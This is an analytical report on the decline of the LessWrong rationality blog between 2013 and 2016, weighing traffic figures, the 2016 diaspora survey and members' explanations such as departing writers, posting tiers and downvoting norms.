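# Why LessWrong declined between 2013 and 2016: the causes its participants proposed

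## What LessWrong was and how far its activity fell

LessWrong is a community blog about human rationality, which includes how people form beliefs, where their reasoning goes wrong and what they can do about it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, founded it in February 2009. This report covers the original site, which ran until a new team relaunched it in late 2017.

LessWrong grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog that started in November 2006 with Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson as its main writers. According to LessWrong's own history page, Yudkowsky was making too little progress on AI safety alone, and he found the people on his earlier mailing list unable to reason in ways he thought obvious. He began blogging to teach the thinking skills he believed the work required. His long series of essays, the Sequences, became the new site's founding material, and Overcoming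 Bias became Hanson's personal blog. LessWrong opened to posts from ordinary users on 5 March 2009, according to *Timeline of the rationality community*.

The site's software came from Reddit. Users voted posts and comments up or down, and the votes added up to a karma score for both the piece and its author. Posts went into one of two sections. Main held polished articles, the best of which editors featured as promoted posts, and Discussion held less substantial posts. *Data Analysis of LW*, a 2019 study of the site's database, found a median length of about 1,000 words in Main and 300 in Discussion. Questions and remarks too small for Discussion went in the comments of a regular post called the Open Thread.

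LessWrong had close ties to two organisations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's AI safety organisation, gained supporters and publicity from the site. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) ran workshops that taught the same material as the site's essays. A software company, Trike Apps, maintained the code. Many readers found the site through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR), Yudkowsky's serial novel about a Harry Potter with a scientific education.

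### Three threads about the decline

Members argued about the site's decline for years, and three threads on LessWrong itself hold most of the explanations they offered.

The earliest, *[Meta] The Decline of Discussion*, dates from the late spring of 2014. It showed members charts of falling participation, asked what the site was for, and suggested several remedies, including letting LessWrong fade away with honour. The theories about the decline came from commenters. One reported that a friend who had been around since 2010 thought LessWrong was best viewed as an archive.

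In December 2015 a user called Vaniver posted *LessWrong 2.0*, having already talked to several of the prominent writers who had left and to MIRI and Trike Apps, who were willing to make changes and pay for them. Under the proposal, LessWrong would either become good at gathering the community's news, introducing newcomers to its ideas and organising meetups, or close to new posts and comments and stay online as a library. Vaniver leaned heavily towards the library.

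Anna Salamon, a co-founder of CFAR, argued the opposite in November 2016. In her post, *On the importance of Less Wrong, or another single conversational locus*, she wrote that people working on very hard problems need one conversation in which they can count on each other to have read the same things and to answer objections. She argued that the community had lost this and should try to get it back. Commenters quickly turned to who would be in charge.

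### The traffic record

Anyone could see that the site was quieter. How much quieter became clear in 2017, after Kaj Sotala passed its Google Analytics figures to Vipul Naik, who asked Issa Rice to write them up. The file that Rice published with *LessWrong analytics post* has a row for every day from 26 February 2009 to 3 January 2017. It counts 19.7 million sessions, meaning visits to the site, and 52.2 million pageviews, meaning pages loaded during those visits. Averaging the rows for April of each year, and for October 2016, the last full month before an attempt at revival, gives this:

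| Month | Pageviews per day | Sessions per day | Pages per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | 8,800 | 2,330 | 3.79 |
| April 2010 | 11,700 | 4,870 | 2.40 |
| April 2011 | 24,800 | 6,270 | 3.96 |
| April 2012 | 32,400 | 10,520 | 3.08 |
| April 2013 | 26,500 | 10,000 | 2.65 |
| April 2014 | 19,400 | 7,790 | 2.49 |
| April 2015 | 18,700 | 8,140 | 2.30 |
| April 2016 | 12,100 | 6,230 | 1.95 |
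| October 2016 | 9,500 | 5,320 | 1.79 |

LessWrong's monthly pageviews peaked in April 2012. By April 2016 they had fallen by 63 per cent, and by October 2016 by 71 per cent, to roughly their level in the spring when the site opened. (The site's history page gives a peak of "over 15,000 pageviews a day", but the actual peak was more than twice that.) Visits fell less, by 41 per cent between April 2012 and April 2016. People also opened fewer pages per visit, which reduced pageviews by about as much as the fall in visits did.

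Pages per visit also fell before there was any lasting drop in visits. Visits fell to about 8,750 a day in May 2012 and stayed below their April level through the summer. They recovered in the autumn and peaked at about 10,900 a day in November 2012 and again in January 2013. By then, pageviews were already some way below their peak.

The number of pageviews per visit matters because regular members and passing visitors use the site differently. A regular member opens the front page or the list of new posts, follows a few links and looks for replies to old comments. Someone who arrives from a search engine or a link on another site usually reads one page and leaves. The file does not record where visits came from, but both patterns are easy to see in it. On 29 September 2010, during a sudden spike typical of a popular outside link, the site had 40,229 visits and only 53,376 pageviews, about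 1.3 per visit. On an ordinary Thursday in April 2011, it had 6,259 visits and 28,631 pageviews, about 4.6 per visit.

Rice's figures for individual pages support this. Of the visits that began on the front page, 34 per cent went no further, compared with 28 per cent for the list of new Discussion posts. The share was 89 per cent for "The Science of Happiness", one of the most-read articles on the site, and 86 per cent for "How to Beat Procrastination". Old articles like these could keep drawing visitors from searches regardless of what happened to the community.

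So the fall from 3.1 pages per visit to 1.95 suggests that regular readers made up a shrinking share of the traffic, and that the count of visits makes the site's later years look better than they were. But a low ratio doesn't prove decline. It was only 2.40 in April 2010, when LessWrong was growing fast and outside links were sending it bursts of new people. Sessions also measure visits rather than people, so the same numbers would appear if every regular had stayed but found less new material to open.

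Accounts differ on when the decline began. *LessWrong analytics (February 2009 to January 2017)*, Rice's overview of the file, describes a general decline "starting in early 2012". Ruben Bloom's 2019 *A Brief History of LessWrong* puts the decline in 2015 and 2016. *Data Analysis of LW* describes a "Great Decline of 2015-2017", with most measures peaking around 2011 and then holding steady or slipping slowly until 2015.

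They differ partly because they counted different people. The database study covered only logged-in users, who had less than a tenth as many page views as anonymous readers. But the traffic file is consistent with both dates. Total page views were 10.1 million in 2012, 8.6 million in 2013, 7.2 million in 2014 and 6.2 million in 2015, a loss of around 15 per cent each year. In 2016 they dropped by a third, to 4.1 million. The decline people remember was the steepest part of a fall that had been under way since 2012. A problem that first arose in 2014 or 2015 might therefore explain the sharp drop in 2016, but not the start of the decline.

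Pageviews rose twice during the decline. They climbed to about 23,000 a day in March 2015, as Yudkowsky was publishing the last chapters of HPMOR, but were back at 18,700 by April. The second rise followed Salamon's post. On Tuesday 29 November 2016, two days after the thread began, the site had 16,486 pageviews, against 11,994 the Tuesday before. A call from a respected member could evidently bring people back to look. The average for December was 12,400 a day, well above October's but only about the same as in April of that year. By the last week of December, which was a holiday week, the average had fallen to about 10,000.

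### Posts and karma

Traffic measures how much people read the site. The best contemporary evidence of how much they wrote is in the 2014 charts, which a member drew from a dataset that another user, Alexandros, had collected. The charts cover only Discussion posts with positive karma. The monthly number of these posts had fallen since 2011, though the trend over the final year was less clear. The total karma that users gave each month had also fallen, while average karma per post stayed fairly steady.

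*[Meta] The Decline of Discussion* asks whether members were writing less but better, and concludes from the steady average karma that they were not. That is a reasonable first reading, but the average is weak evidence because a post's karma depends on how many people see it as well as on how much they like it. Pageviews fell by 40 per cent between April 2012 and April 2014. If the number of voters fell nearly as fast, a steady average means that each post was winning votes from a larger share of them, which might reflect better posts, more generous voters, or fewer posts competing for attention. The charts also leave out posts that scored zero or below, so they would not show a rise in the number of such posts.

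The charts do show that the supply of acceptable posts was shrinking well before the site's worst years, and it kept shrinking. In *LessWrong 2.0*, Vaniver quoted a comment that cited the public list of top contributors over the previous 30 days. Only seven people had earned more than 100 karma, and 58 was enough for a place in the top fifteen.

### The 2016 survey

LessWrong had surveyed its members since 2009, and the 2016 survey was meant to reach people who had left. According to *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* (2016), it ran from 24 March to 1 May and drew 3,083 respondents. "Diaspora" was the members' word for the blogs, Tumblr and Facebook pages and other places where they had scattered. The organiser, who posted as ingres, began the project as market research for a website aimed at the same readers, so many questions were about what was wrong with LessWrong and what a successor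 should offer.

The organisers announced the survey on LessWrong, opened it to the diaspora and accepted anyone who chose to answer. Turnout was twice that of the previous survey, which had 1,503 respondents according to *This LessWrong Survey had the lowest turnout since Scott's original survey*. Because the invitation was broader this time, the increase does not show that the community grew. The share of women rose from 11.9 to 16.2 per cent, and *Calibration Question And Probability Question Analysis* suggests the broader invitation as one possible explanation. One respondent in ten had never heard of the Sequences.

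Of the survey's respondents, 84.6 per cent had not commented on LessWrong in the past year, which Ingres called "a pretty damning portrait" of the site's vitality. The figure is less damning than it looks, because two thirds of respondents had never commented at all: 1,120 had only read the site without an account, and another 270 had registered but never contributed. Of the 668 who had ever contributed, nearly half were still commenting, though rarely, with 312 people reporting a comment within the year. Only 24 people commented more than once a week, which is probably a better measure of how little discussion remained.

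The survey also asked people where they were currently active. The published table gives 11.5 per cent for LessWrong and 27.1 per cent for Slate Star Codex, the blog that Scott Alexander, one of LessWrong's most popular writers, had started in 2013. Those percentages count everyone who skipped the question. Of the 1,950 people who answered it, 353 were active on LessWrong, which is 18 per cent, and 832 on Slate Star Codex, which is 43 per cent. Rationalist Tumblr, with 350, had all but caught up with LessWrong. (Ingres had slipped in a fake community to catch people who ticked every box. Four did.)

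This is good evidence of migration, with some limits. Respondents could tick several places, and many of the 832 may never have belonged to LessWrong. Some people also moved in the other direction, since 241 respondents had discovered LessWrong through Slate Star Codex. The question about when people had last posted gives firmer evidence. Of the 642 who had ever posted on the site, 310 had not done so for more than a year, yet they still filled in a long questionnaire for the community. They had stopped writing on LessWrong without losing touch with its people. They may not have been typical, however, because anyone who had lost interest altogether was unlikely to see or finish the survey.

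The survey is much weaker on causes. Respondents could write in what had been wrong with LessWrong at its peak, and ingres sorted the answers by hand. The most common intellectual complaints were narrow scholarship (20 mentions), arrogance (16), too much theory (14) and lack of rigour (14). The most common community complaints were an unwelcoming atmosphere (12), too much theory (12) and groupthink (11). Fewer than 1% of the 3,083 respondents made even the most common complaint. Ingres warned that the sorting was rough and admitted forgetting to ask what had been good.

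The complaints also concern the site at its height, when these faults had not kept people away. Linking a fault to the decline would require evidence that it grew worse, or that it mattered more to the people who left than to those who stayed. A one-time survey of volunteers looking back over several years cannot provide either. A reader who reanalyzed the data found that people who had both read and commented on the site were more likely than others to object to overly high standards and to the website's design. This suggests what bothered contributors, but the same reader found little correlation between one complaint and another, and no typical complainer. Ingres did not count the complaints about the site as it stood in 2016, remarking that they were much the same, with more people saying "It's dead."

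Of the 1,646 people who answered whether they would come back, 557 said yes, 205 said yes on certain conditions, 216 said no, and 668 said they had never left. But only 353 called themselves active on the site. Ingres guessed that the 668 meant they had never left the community, not the website. Counting everyone active on the site or at its meetups gives only 493 people, which leaves about a quarter of the 668 unexplained.

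The conditions that people wrote in were overwhelmingly about content. They wanted a reason to visit, and ingres concluded that no improvement in usability would make up for the lack of one. When asked what a successor should have more of, 78 per cent chose data and the testing of ideas, and 71 per cent chose attention to outside sources. These answers are believable as an account of what readers wanted, but they do not explain why content had become scarce. Readers gradually leave a site with little new on it, and writers have less reason to post where fewer people will read them, so once a decline begins, a shortage of good posts is both a cause and a result of it.

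## The main writers left

Many members thought good posts had become scarce because a handful of people had written most of them and then stopped. One commenter in *On the importance of Less Wrong, or another single conversational locus* wrote that "people go where the content is." The commenter hated the interface of Slate Star Codex but read it anyway because Scott Alexander wrote there, and predicted that discussion on LessWrong would pick up only if its best-known writers came back. Sarah Constantin, who had herself left to work at MetaMed, a medical research company, described a "sudden exodus of talent" that slowed posting and made the site lose momentum.

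Hardly anyone disputed that the writers had gone. The arguments were about why they went, and whether the site would have declined anyway.

### The departures

Yudkowsky withdrew in stages, so "Yudkowsky left" can refer to either of two events about four years apart. His daily essays for the Sequences ended in the spring of 2009, soon after LessWrong opened. He turned to HPMOR, which brought newcomers to the site from 2010, and to full-time AI research at MIRI. According to EA Forum's *LessWrong*, a short history on a site for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good), he made fan fiction his main work around 2013. According to a hostile wiki article, also titled *LessWrong*, he largely dropped out of discussions after 2013, though he still commented occasionally.

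Most of what members knew about Yudkowsky's reasons for leaving was second-hand. According to the wiki article, he left because the site "isn't fun anymore". One commenter vaguely remembered him saying that LessWrong dragged him into endless arguments with people trying to score points, whereas on Facebook he could block anyone he found tiresome. Another thought he liked the control Facebook gave him, but admitted not understanding the matter very well. Both accounts fit his behavior. He occasionally banned people from the LessWrong Facebook group for very poor posts, and a commenter expected that if he had banned someone from LessWrong itself, he would have met "a storm of criticism".

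The new team made several changes at Yudkowsky's request after the relaunch, but he still did not return. Another commenter observed that by then he was spending more time on Twitter than on Facebook, with little real discussion under his posts. Twitter also lets people block each other, so control may still have mattered to him, but he does not seem to have been looking for better discussion.

Luke Muehlhauser (lukeprog) and Nate Soares (So8res) became prominent after Yudkowsky's essays ended. A commenter in Salamon's thread called them "rising stars" and said that both stopped posting regularly some time after MIRI recruited them, when their priorities shifted. But in 2015, as Soares was becoming MIRI's executive director, he was still publishing once or twice a week on his own blog, Minding Our Way. His new job can't have been the only reason his essays no longer appeared on LessWrong.

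Constantin also named Anna Salamon, who had gone to run CFAR, among the losses. In the 2014 thread about the decline, a commenter said that Michael Vassar had brought many LessWrong users with him into MetaMed, where they probably prioritized long hours at work over writing blog posts. It is less clear whether CFAR drew writers away, since its staff were, as Vaniver noted in *LessWrong 2.0*, among the most frequent contributors left from the founding community.

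Scott Alexander moved his writing to Slate Star Codex in 2013. Alexandros, who wrote the opening comment in Salamon's thread, said that Alexander had cited LessWrong's avoidance of politics as one of his reasons. *Comment on 'A history of the rationality community?'* (Alexander, 2017) gives Alexander's own account of how the members scattered. An AI-generated abstract of it lists conflicts over approaches to rationality, political disagreements and awkward social dynamics as causes.

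By 2015 Alexander had a low opinion of the people still on LessWrong. He wrote on Tumblr that, with a few exceptions such as Stuart Armstrong, they were a "pack of unquiet spirits" haunting a site its founders had abandoned. Vaniver quoted the remark near the top of *LessWrong 2.0*. It is better evidence of why Alexander stayed away than of why he left.

### The booster rocket

Vaniver suggested in the same post that LessWrong had faded partly because it had succeeded, like a booster rocket that lifts its payload and then falls away. By then MIRI had a strong funding base and as much publicity as it wanted, so Yudkowsky could do research with a team instead of writing essays to build support. Vaniver thought readers outgrew the site in a similar way, because anyone who wants to improve eventually has to do more than read about it. Viliam Bur had raised the same possibility in 2014, asking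 whether a website that taught "winning" was bound to destroy itself. People who start a company, join a local group or even take up exercise have less time to argue online.

This explanation fits Yudkowsky and the people MIRI hired well. It fits Alexander less well, because he was still writing for the public. It also leaves open whether the site had finished its work. One former regular wrote in Salamon's thread that they had once spent a lot of time correcting errors of reasoning on LessWrong, then gave it up for work that seemed "more important". In hindsight, they thought the corrections had been worth more than they seemed at the time.

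Offline friendships also took the place of posting. The 2014 commenter described how people became close friends at CFAR workshops, moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, shared houses, started businesses together and kept in touch through Facebook and private mailing lists. One person who replied to *LessWrong 2.0* had an old list of half-finished ideas for posts but could go weeks without meeting anyone outside the community, and found it easier to raise an idea at a party or with roommates than to write an essay and have strangers judge whether it was in the right section. Members who lived elsewhere lost those conversations. A reader who had followed the site since before it was called LessWrong complained in 2015 of feeling left behind.

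The organisations that grew out of the site also gave it little in return. Yudkowsky had argued that rationality was the common interest of many causes, since each would gain from people learning to think more clearly. Vaniver agreed, but said that most of these causes were free riding, drawing on LessWrong's readers without writing for it. Even CFAR, whose mission was closest to the site's own, mostly overlapped with it instead of supporting it. Vaniver thought this was the right choice for CFAR, which had benefited from keeping its distance from LessWrong's peculiarities. Vaniver also judged that every post promoted since April 2015 had directed the community's attention to something, as an announcement of a fundraiser or an event does. A commenter the following year said that the recent articles in Main made the site look like a corporate blog.

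Free riding helps explain why the supply of essays did not recover. It explains the first departures less well, because the causes had to attract writers and readers from LessWrong before their supporters could neglect the site.

### Independence, politics and reputation

Some writers had good reasons to prefer their own sites. Vaniver thought Slate Star Codex had shown that authors do better when they control how their work is presented, and suspected that Alexander got so much mainstream attention because linking to a one-man blog was safer for journalists than linking to LessWrong. Alexandros argued that strong writers enjoy their independence, and that LessWrong had lost Robin Hanson on the first day by insisting on hosting everything itself. Someone replied that many strong writers publish on Medium or in newspapers, and that many had once been happy to publish on LessWrong.

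Even copying posts to LessWrong could draw readers away from a writer's own blog. A blogger in Salamon's thread warned that Google might rank LessWrong's copy above the original and treat the author's own site as the duplicate. And if everything good appeared on LessWrong, readers would have no reason to visit a small blog. These drawbacks matter most to writers who can attract an audience alone. A beginner gets far more readers from a busy group site, so a site like LessWrong is most likely to lose writers once they have become popular.

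Another commenter thought people across the internet were moving from blogs and forums to social media, where they felt less exposed to unfriendly critics. That would have hurt any community blog, but it does not explain why Alexander's ordinary blog succeeded in the same years.

The norm against discussing politics goes back to Yudkowsky's essay "Politics is the Mind-Killer", which argued that people debating politics try to win for their side instead of looking for the best answer. According to the critical wiki article *LessWrong*, he meant it for the comment section of Overcoming Bias, and the community quickly adopted it as a rule. Alexandros thought the rule had cost the site its best writer, whose blog, Slate Star Codex, discussed politics and had grown much larger than LessWrong. RealClearPolitics, an American political news site, had even linked to the blog from its front page. Someone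 replied that the comments on Slate Star Codex were "a case study in exactly why we don't want to discuss politics".

Members did not always follow the rule. One commenter on *LessWrong 2.0* remembered lively debates about feminism, pick-up artistry and neoreaction, an anti-democratic movement that had gathered followers online, until mass downvoting soured them. Politics also drove people away for opposite reasons. Andrew Hickey, a former reader quoted in the wiki article, was disgusted by a persistent racist and by the pick-up artists. A defender of neoreaction said in 2015 that its followers had left because LessWrong was a bad place to say anything politically incorrect. Relaxing the rule might have kept some of these people, but probably not both groups.

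The rule was older than the site, so it can't explain why the decline began when it did. But it helps explain why Alexander would want to publish elsewhere once he had political essays to write.

Members also blamed the site's reputation, especially the Roko's basilisk affair. In July 2010 a user called Roko speculated that a future benevolent AI might punish people who had understood the need for it but had not given all they could to help build it. Yudkowsky deleted the post and tried to suppress discussion of the idea. Six years later, a commenter in Salamon's thread still avoided mentioning that they had attended a CFAR workshop, for fear that people would think of "those basilisk people". Ryan Carey wrote in the same thread that academic communities such as machine learning and policy thought less of posts on LessWrong than of posts elsewhere.

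The basilisk affair did not put readers off at the time, and daily pageviews more than doubled between April 2010 and April 2011. The affair may have mattered more to writers, who had careers to think about and could publish under their own names elsewhere. One commenter attributed Yudkowsky's reluctance to moderate LessWrong to the criticism he received over the basilisk, which would help explain why Facebook appealed to him.

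### Whether the departures fit the traffic

LessWrong's pageviews nearly quadrupled in the three years after Yudkowsky's daily posts ended. Other people were writing, and newcomers could still read the Sequences. So the end of his daily posts cannot by itself explain a decline that began in 2012.

Yudkowsky's novel HPMOR may have hidden some of the effect of the writers' departure. In the 2016 survey, 26.4 per cent of respondents said they had found LessWrong through the novel. Its author's notes linked to the site, where readers could find hundreds of his essays. Yudkowsky had stopped writing regularly for LessWrong, but the novel was still bringing in readers, who could have replaced people who left.

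Traffic around the end of the novel is consistent with this. Pageviews rose briefly in March 2015, when the last chapters appeared. In April they were only slightly lower than a year earlier, but by April 2016 they had dropped by another 35 per cent. Losing a steady source of newcomers might explain part of that drop, though the site had other troubles by then, and the traffic file does not show who had come because of the novel.

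Alexander's move and Yudkowsky's second withdrawal came too late to have started the decline. Both date from about 2013. By April of that year pageviews had already fallen 18 per cent from their peak, and the number of well-received Discussion posts had been falling since 2011. The two men's absence could still have deepened the decline and made it harder to reverse. CFAR's founding in 2012 fits the timing of the peak better, but its staff went on posting.

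Some writers returned in late 2016, which provides another test of this explanation, though a weak one. Constantin and others had been recruiting bloggers, and Salamon listed seven recent posts by Constantin, the AI researcher Paul Christiano and a user called Benquo. Neither Yudkowsky nor Alexander was on the list. The rise in traffic was already fading by the end of December, roughly as the commenter who wanted the famous writers back had predicted. But Salamon's appeal was also drawing people to the site, so the traffic figures do not show how many came for the new posts.

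### Why nobody filled the gap

A user called Morendil warned in Salamon's thread against assuming that the departures had caused the decline just because they came first. When prominent writers leave, they also make room for others, and Morendil thought it might be worth finding out why nobody had taken their place.

The simplest explanation was that new writers, Muehlhauser and Soares, had taken Yudkowsky's place for a while, but MIRI hired them. MIRI recruited partly from LessWrong, so anyone who became impressive enough to replace Yudkowsky there was also likely to be offered a job working with him.

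Constantin argued that accomplished people tend to withdraw to a "VIP island", leaving everyone else short of role models. Someone replied that this was because of the members' age. Most were at the stage of life for building careers, and the community had too few older people focused on developing the next generation or preserving what earlier members had made. Another participant thought the famous writers could put people off even when they were present, and found the near-worship of some members so alienating that it was sometimes impossible to read Alexander's and Yudkowsky's work.

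The departures may also have lowered the standard of discussion among those who stayed. One commenter argued that people accept subtle criticism mainly from someone they already respect, and that votes are too crude to replace it. When Yudkowsky and Alexander stopped posting, the site therefore lost two of the people best able to correct others, along with their essays.

Writing something new had also become harder. Vaniver suggested in *LessWrong 2.0* that there was a limited amount to say about rationality, at least in 2012, and that once people had said it, nobody was sure what should come next. Vipul Naik said that by 2016 readers had seen most of the basic speculation, so a quick, speculative post that might have succeeded in 2011 no longer held their attention.

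As readers moved to Alexander's blog, Slate Star Codex, new writers had less reason to post on LessWrong, but they could only comment on the blog because Alexander was the only one who posted there. In 2015, members living in a shared house in Berkeley worried that the blog therefore could not train replacements for the writers who had left. One commenter reasoned that if eight established writers had each drifted away as they saw the others posting less, a single returning writer would find the other seven still missing and would soon leave again. When Vaniver asked the departed writers about returning at the same time, everyone who answered was interested, and they often had material they thought they could prepare. Their interest suggests that by then some were staying away largely because the others were.

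In 2019, two members were still arguing over whether the writers' departure was the real cause of the decline. One said the site's norms had originally caused it and sent people elsewhere. The other replied that communities gather around reliable sources of good writing, that people who can produce a lot of it are very rare, and that once Yudkowsky was inactive the "intellectual energy" had followed Alexander to Slate Star Codex. When asked for a prediction that would separate the two explanations, the first member said there was none, because they were compatible. In that member's view, norms affect whether a site can attract, develop and keep good writers, and LessWrong had failed to keep them.

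A third participant agreed that readers had followed Alexander, but thought the comments on his blog were worse than LessWrong's at their best. Another suspected that people remembered only the best of the early comments. If the comparison is fair, it supports the view that readers left to follow the writer, since people looking for better discussion would not have found it on his blog. But some may have wanted a less demanding place to talk. A commenter in Salamon's thread thought people had moved to Slate Star Codex, despite its awful layout, because nobody could vote on their comments there.

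Members' move to Tumblr is harder to explain as following one writer. Alexander posted there too, but so did many other members, and by 2016 almost as many survey respondents were active on rationalist Tumblr as on LessWrong. At least some of them probably went there because they found it easier to post.

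## Posting rules and standards that discouraged contributors

Before posting an idea on LessWrong, a member had to decide whether it counted as rationality, and then whether it was good enough for Main, good enough for Discussion or small enough for the Open Thread. A wrong guess could bring downvotes or a comment that the post belonged somewhere else. On Tumblr, the same member could post a half-formed idea without making these decisions.

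In *LessWrong 2.0*, Vaniver described how this uncertainty could shrink a site. Authors who can't tell what is on topic, or where to post it, write less, and the shortage of posts drives away readers and more authors. Some authors may instead post their ideas somewhere less visible, such as a comment in the Open Thread, which leaves the list of new posts just as empty.

Once this loop is running, it looks much the same whatever started it, so falling post counts and traffic cannot show that confusion about the rules was to blame. That evidence has to come from people who held back from contributing, several of whom explained why.

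### What counted as on topic

Vaniver's example of the problem was effective altruism. Many members cared about it, but nobody had settled whether it was a core subject of the site. People who replied to *LessWrong 2.0* disagreed widely. One wanted to build the movement's principles into an online alternative to academia, and ingres, who later ran the 2016 survey, said this would put many people off. Another reader visited less often because they had to wade through articles on the subject. A third said many effective altruists had discovered the movement through LessWrong, and saw this as a reason to keep the site going. An author with an essay about charity could expect some readers to consider it a nuisance, even if others thought it central to the site.

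The member with the old list of half-finished posts, whom a reply identifies as Alicorn, had lost track of which ideas were "rationality things" and which were just things to discuss with rationalists, "because those are the cool people". When in doubt, Alicorn assumed an idea was the second kind and didn't post it. Alicorn wanted a place for those ideas, where a one-paragraph post would be normal.

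Another commenter suspected that uncertainty was pushing people towards mathematical posts, which felt safer because readers will probably disagree with an opinion but can't dispute a correctly solved equation. A newcomer agreed, and admitted to hesitating even over that reply, in case mere agreement was not "LW-worthy". Others doubted that the posts had become more mathematical, and one member offered to bet $30 to $10 that they had. Nobody in the thread reported counting old posts, which would have settled the question.

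The year before, Viliam Bur had argued in *[Meta] The Decline of Discussion* that Yudkowsky had already written the general theory, so members should write about whatever they knew and cared about, without worrying that it "isn't about rationality". When one member said that posts in Main should relate directly to rationality, another replied that this standard would have sent much of the Sequences down to Discussion. The Sequences, the site's founding essays, include a series on quantum physics.

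### Main, Discussion and the Open Thread

At the end of 2013, the user with the most karma over the previous 30 days posted *What is the Main/Discussion distinction, and what should it be?* The user wrote that deciding where a post belonged was often enough to make blogging on LessWrong feel like a chore. They had ranked first by a wide margin while too busy with a course to write much, and concluded that far too few good posts were going into Main. A commenter thought promoted articles made sense as the site's public face, but saw no reason for a category of Main posts that editors had not promoted.

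A participant in the 2014 thread about the decline said that posts once suitable for Main had become suitable only for Discussion, and later only for an Open Thread. John_Maxwell_IV gave examples in a 2015 comment on *Lesswrong, Effective Altruism Forum and Slate Star Codex*. He thought that a post editors had featured in Main six years earlier would by then have gone in an Open Thread, and that a recent Discussion post by Vaniver would have been a featured article in 2010.

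Vaniver answered that only the first paragraph of that post seemed interesting, and that Yudkowsky had already written about the post's main example twice. Vaniver was comparing the post with everything already on the site, which a writer in 2009 hardly had to do. The standard could therefore rise every year as posts accumulated, even if nobody decided to raise it.

Two hand-picked examples don't establish a trend, and the 2014 and 2015 comments may come from the same person, since the 2015 commenter mentions having made the argument before. However, a participant in the 2014 thread noted that members had been discussing something like this problem since 2011, so unlike Alexander's departure, it came early enough to have helped start the decline.

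By 2015, authors also had practical reasons to avoid Main. One person who replied to *LessWrong 2.0* listed three: fewer people would see the post, a vote there counted ten times as much towards the author's karma, and the author might not be good enough for Main. Traffic figures posted in the same thread confirm the first. Between 1 January and 3 December 2015, the list of new Discussion posts had 378,000 unique views, the list of promoted posts had 71,000, and the page that showed unpromoted Main posts had 26,000, about a fifteenth as many as Discussion. These figures exclude people who followed the site through a feed reader, but an unpromoted post in Main probably still reached far fewer readers than a post in Discussion.

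This happened to Morendil, the member who had asked why nobody replaced the departed writers. Morendil was never sure what was relevant to LessWrong or what might be promoted, and so wrote tentatively. Editors never promoted several posts that Morendil considered substantial. Morendil could not fully explain having stopped, but thought this might have been part of the reason.

A commenter in an *Open Thread* on the EA Forum, arguing against dividing that site in the same way, called the split one of LessWrong's most unpopular features. But the lowest tier helped some newcomers. One reader who arrived through HPMOR in 2015 posted mainly in the Open Threads and the threads for "stupid questions", where people demanded less polish and less knowledge of the Sequences. Several others thought the Open Threads were the part of the site that still worked.

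### Criticism, low scores and the downvote

John_Maxwell_IV also wrote that he usually started a post excitedly, but a few paragraphs in he would think of a criticism that readers were likely to make. Within an hour he would have thought of so many that he saved the draft, closed the tab and never went back to it. He blamed the site's design as well as its users. On Reddit a post with a poor score drops out of sight, but on LessWrong it stayed visible on the Discussion page. Readers who liked a post tended to upvote it instead of saying so, and he found upvotes less encouraging than compliments.

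One participant agreed, replying that their standard for writing on LessWrong had risen above the one they applied to their own blog, and that meeting it was no longer worth the effort. Another said that members treated even the most offhand post like an academic paper.

Contributors could be discouraged even when their posts scored well. In the 2014 thread, one participant remembered feeling that publishing their post "How to Enjoy Being Wrong" had been a mistake, because almost all the main comments were neutral or negative, even though its karma was well above zero. Looking at it again years later, they realised that the post had done reasonably well. In such cases the discouragement came from the comments, so changing the voting system would not have removed it.

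Vipul Naik gave the fullest account of the problem in Salamon's thread. He wrote that an author who has spent months on a piece can be disheartened to see it get three net upvotes when the top post has 66. On a personal blog, the same piece might reach fewer people, but outsiders would have no score to compare it by. Naik had once tried to console a disappointed author by pointing out that the piece had still drawn a larger response than it would have on a personal blog.

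Naik thought some critics on LessWrong did more harm than the worst commenters on newspaper sites, because readers can see that a bad newspaper comment is bad. On LessWrong, a respected member could misunderstand a post and still sound reasonable, and other members would upvote the mistake. The author then had to spend time correcting it. Naik expected this to happen most when authors wrote about subjects outside the site's usual strengths, which was also where the site most needed new material. He put some of the blame on authors who had not made themselves clear.

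In the exchange that followed, a frequent commenter, Lumifer, remarked that the best way to get an explanation on the internet is to make a confident but false claim. Someone answered that they had noticed him doing this, and that having to explain politely why he was wrong drained their energy and made them less keen to use LessWrong. Lumifer denied making false claims on purpose, but said he did want to discourage low-quality posts and saw nothing wrong with that. A third member defended him, fearing that LessWrong would become an echo chamber if people softened their criticism to keep authors happy.

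Yudkowsky encouraged this attitude in *Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism*, published on 21 April 2009, about seven weeks after the site opened to posts. He argued that good online communities usually die because they refuse to defend themselves. In his account, a fool arrives, the discussion gets slightly worse, and the members with the highest standards and the best alternatives leave first. Moderators hesitate to act because they fear accusations of censorship. Every LessWrong user could vote, so he urged them all to help moderate by downvoting. He wrote that when users want to downvote a comment that seems poor but worry that they merely disagree with it, the comment really is poor at least nine times out of ten.

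Voters who followed that advice ignored the doubt that might have held them back, and they did not have to explain their votes to the author. The advice also became part of how the site presented itself. In 2014, a would-be contributor with unfinished posts could find no list of rules or definition of a core topic. The contributor said that Yudkowsky's essay was the first thing they found that resembled a rule, and called it "not the most encouraging".

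Yudkowsky justified the downvoting policy by arguing that a community must stay fun to stay alive. He was thinking of members whom bad comments would drive away, and gave little attention to those who might stop enjoying the site for fear of writing one. Pageviews rose for three years after he published the essay, so downvoting cannot have caused the decline on its own. It may have mattered more once authors could post the same ideas on Facebook or Tumblr without being downvoted.

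Members were also wary of removing downvotes. When someone proposed a section with only upvotes, one critic called the idea terrible, despite agreeing that Yudkowsky had been too optimistic about downvoting. The critic argued that research takes a long time and rarely attracts downvotes anyway, so the change would mostly reward quick posts, such as an argument or a picture of a cat, which are almost sure to please somebody.

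### Whether the subject was exhausted

Vaniver suggested that by 2012 people had said most of what there was to say about rationality. That would explain why new posts had trouble meeting the standard. The standard may also have been less of a choice than it seemed, because even a generous reader will find a new essay less striking if the best ideas are already on the site.

Some members disagreed that LessWrong had run out of things to write about. One commenter on *LessWrong 2.0*, who was trying to write a new series of posts, thought the community knew a fair amount of applied rationality that the Sequences had failed to get across, and could now try more seriously to write it down. Another complained that LessWrong had never properly examined Yudkowsky's own ideas about how to make advanced AI safe, partly because he discouraged people from criticising them or filling in the gaps. In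 that case, there was plenty left to write about, but the reception authors could expect discouraged them from writing it.

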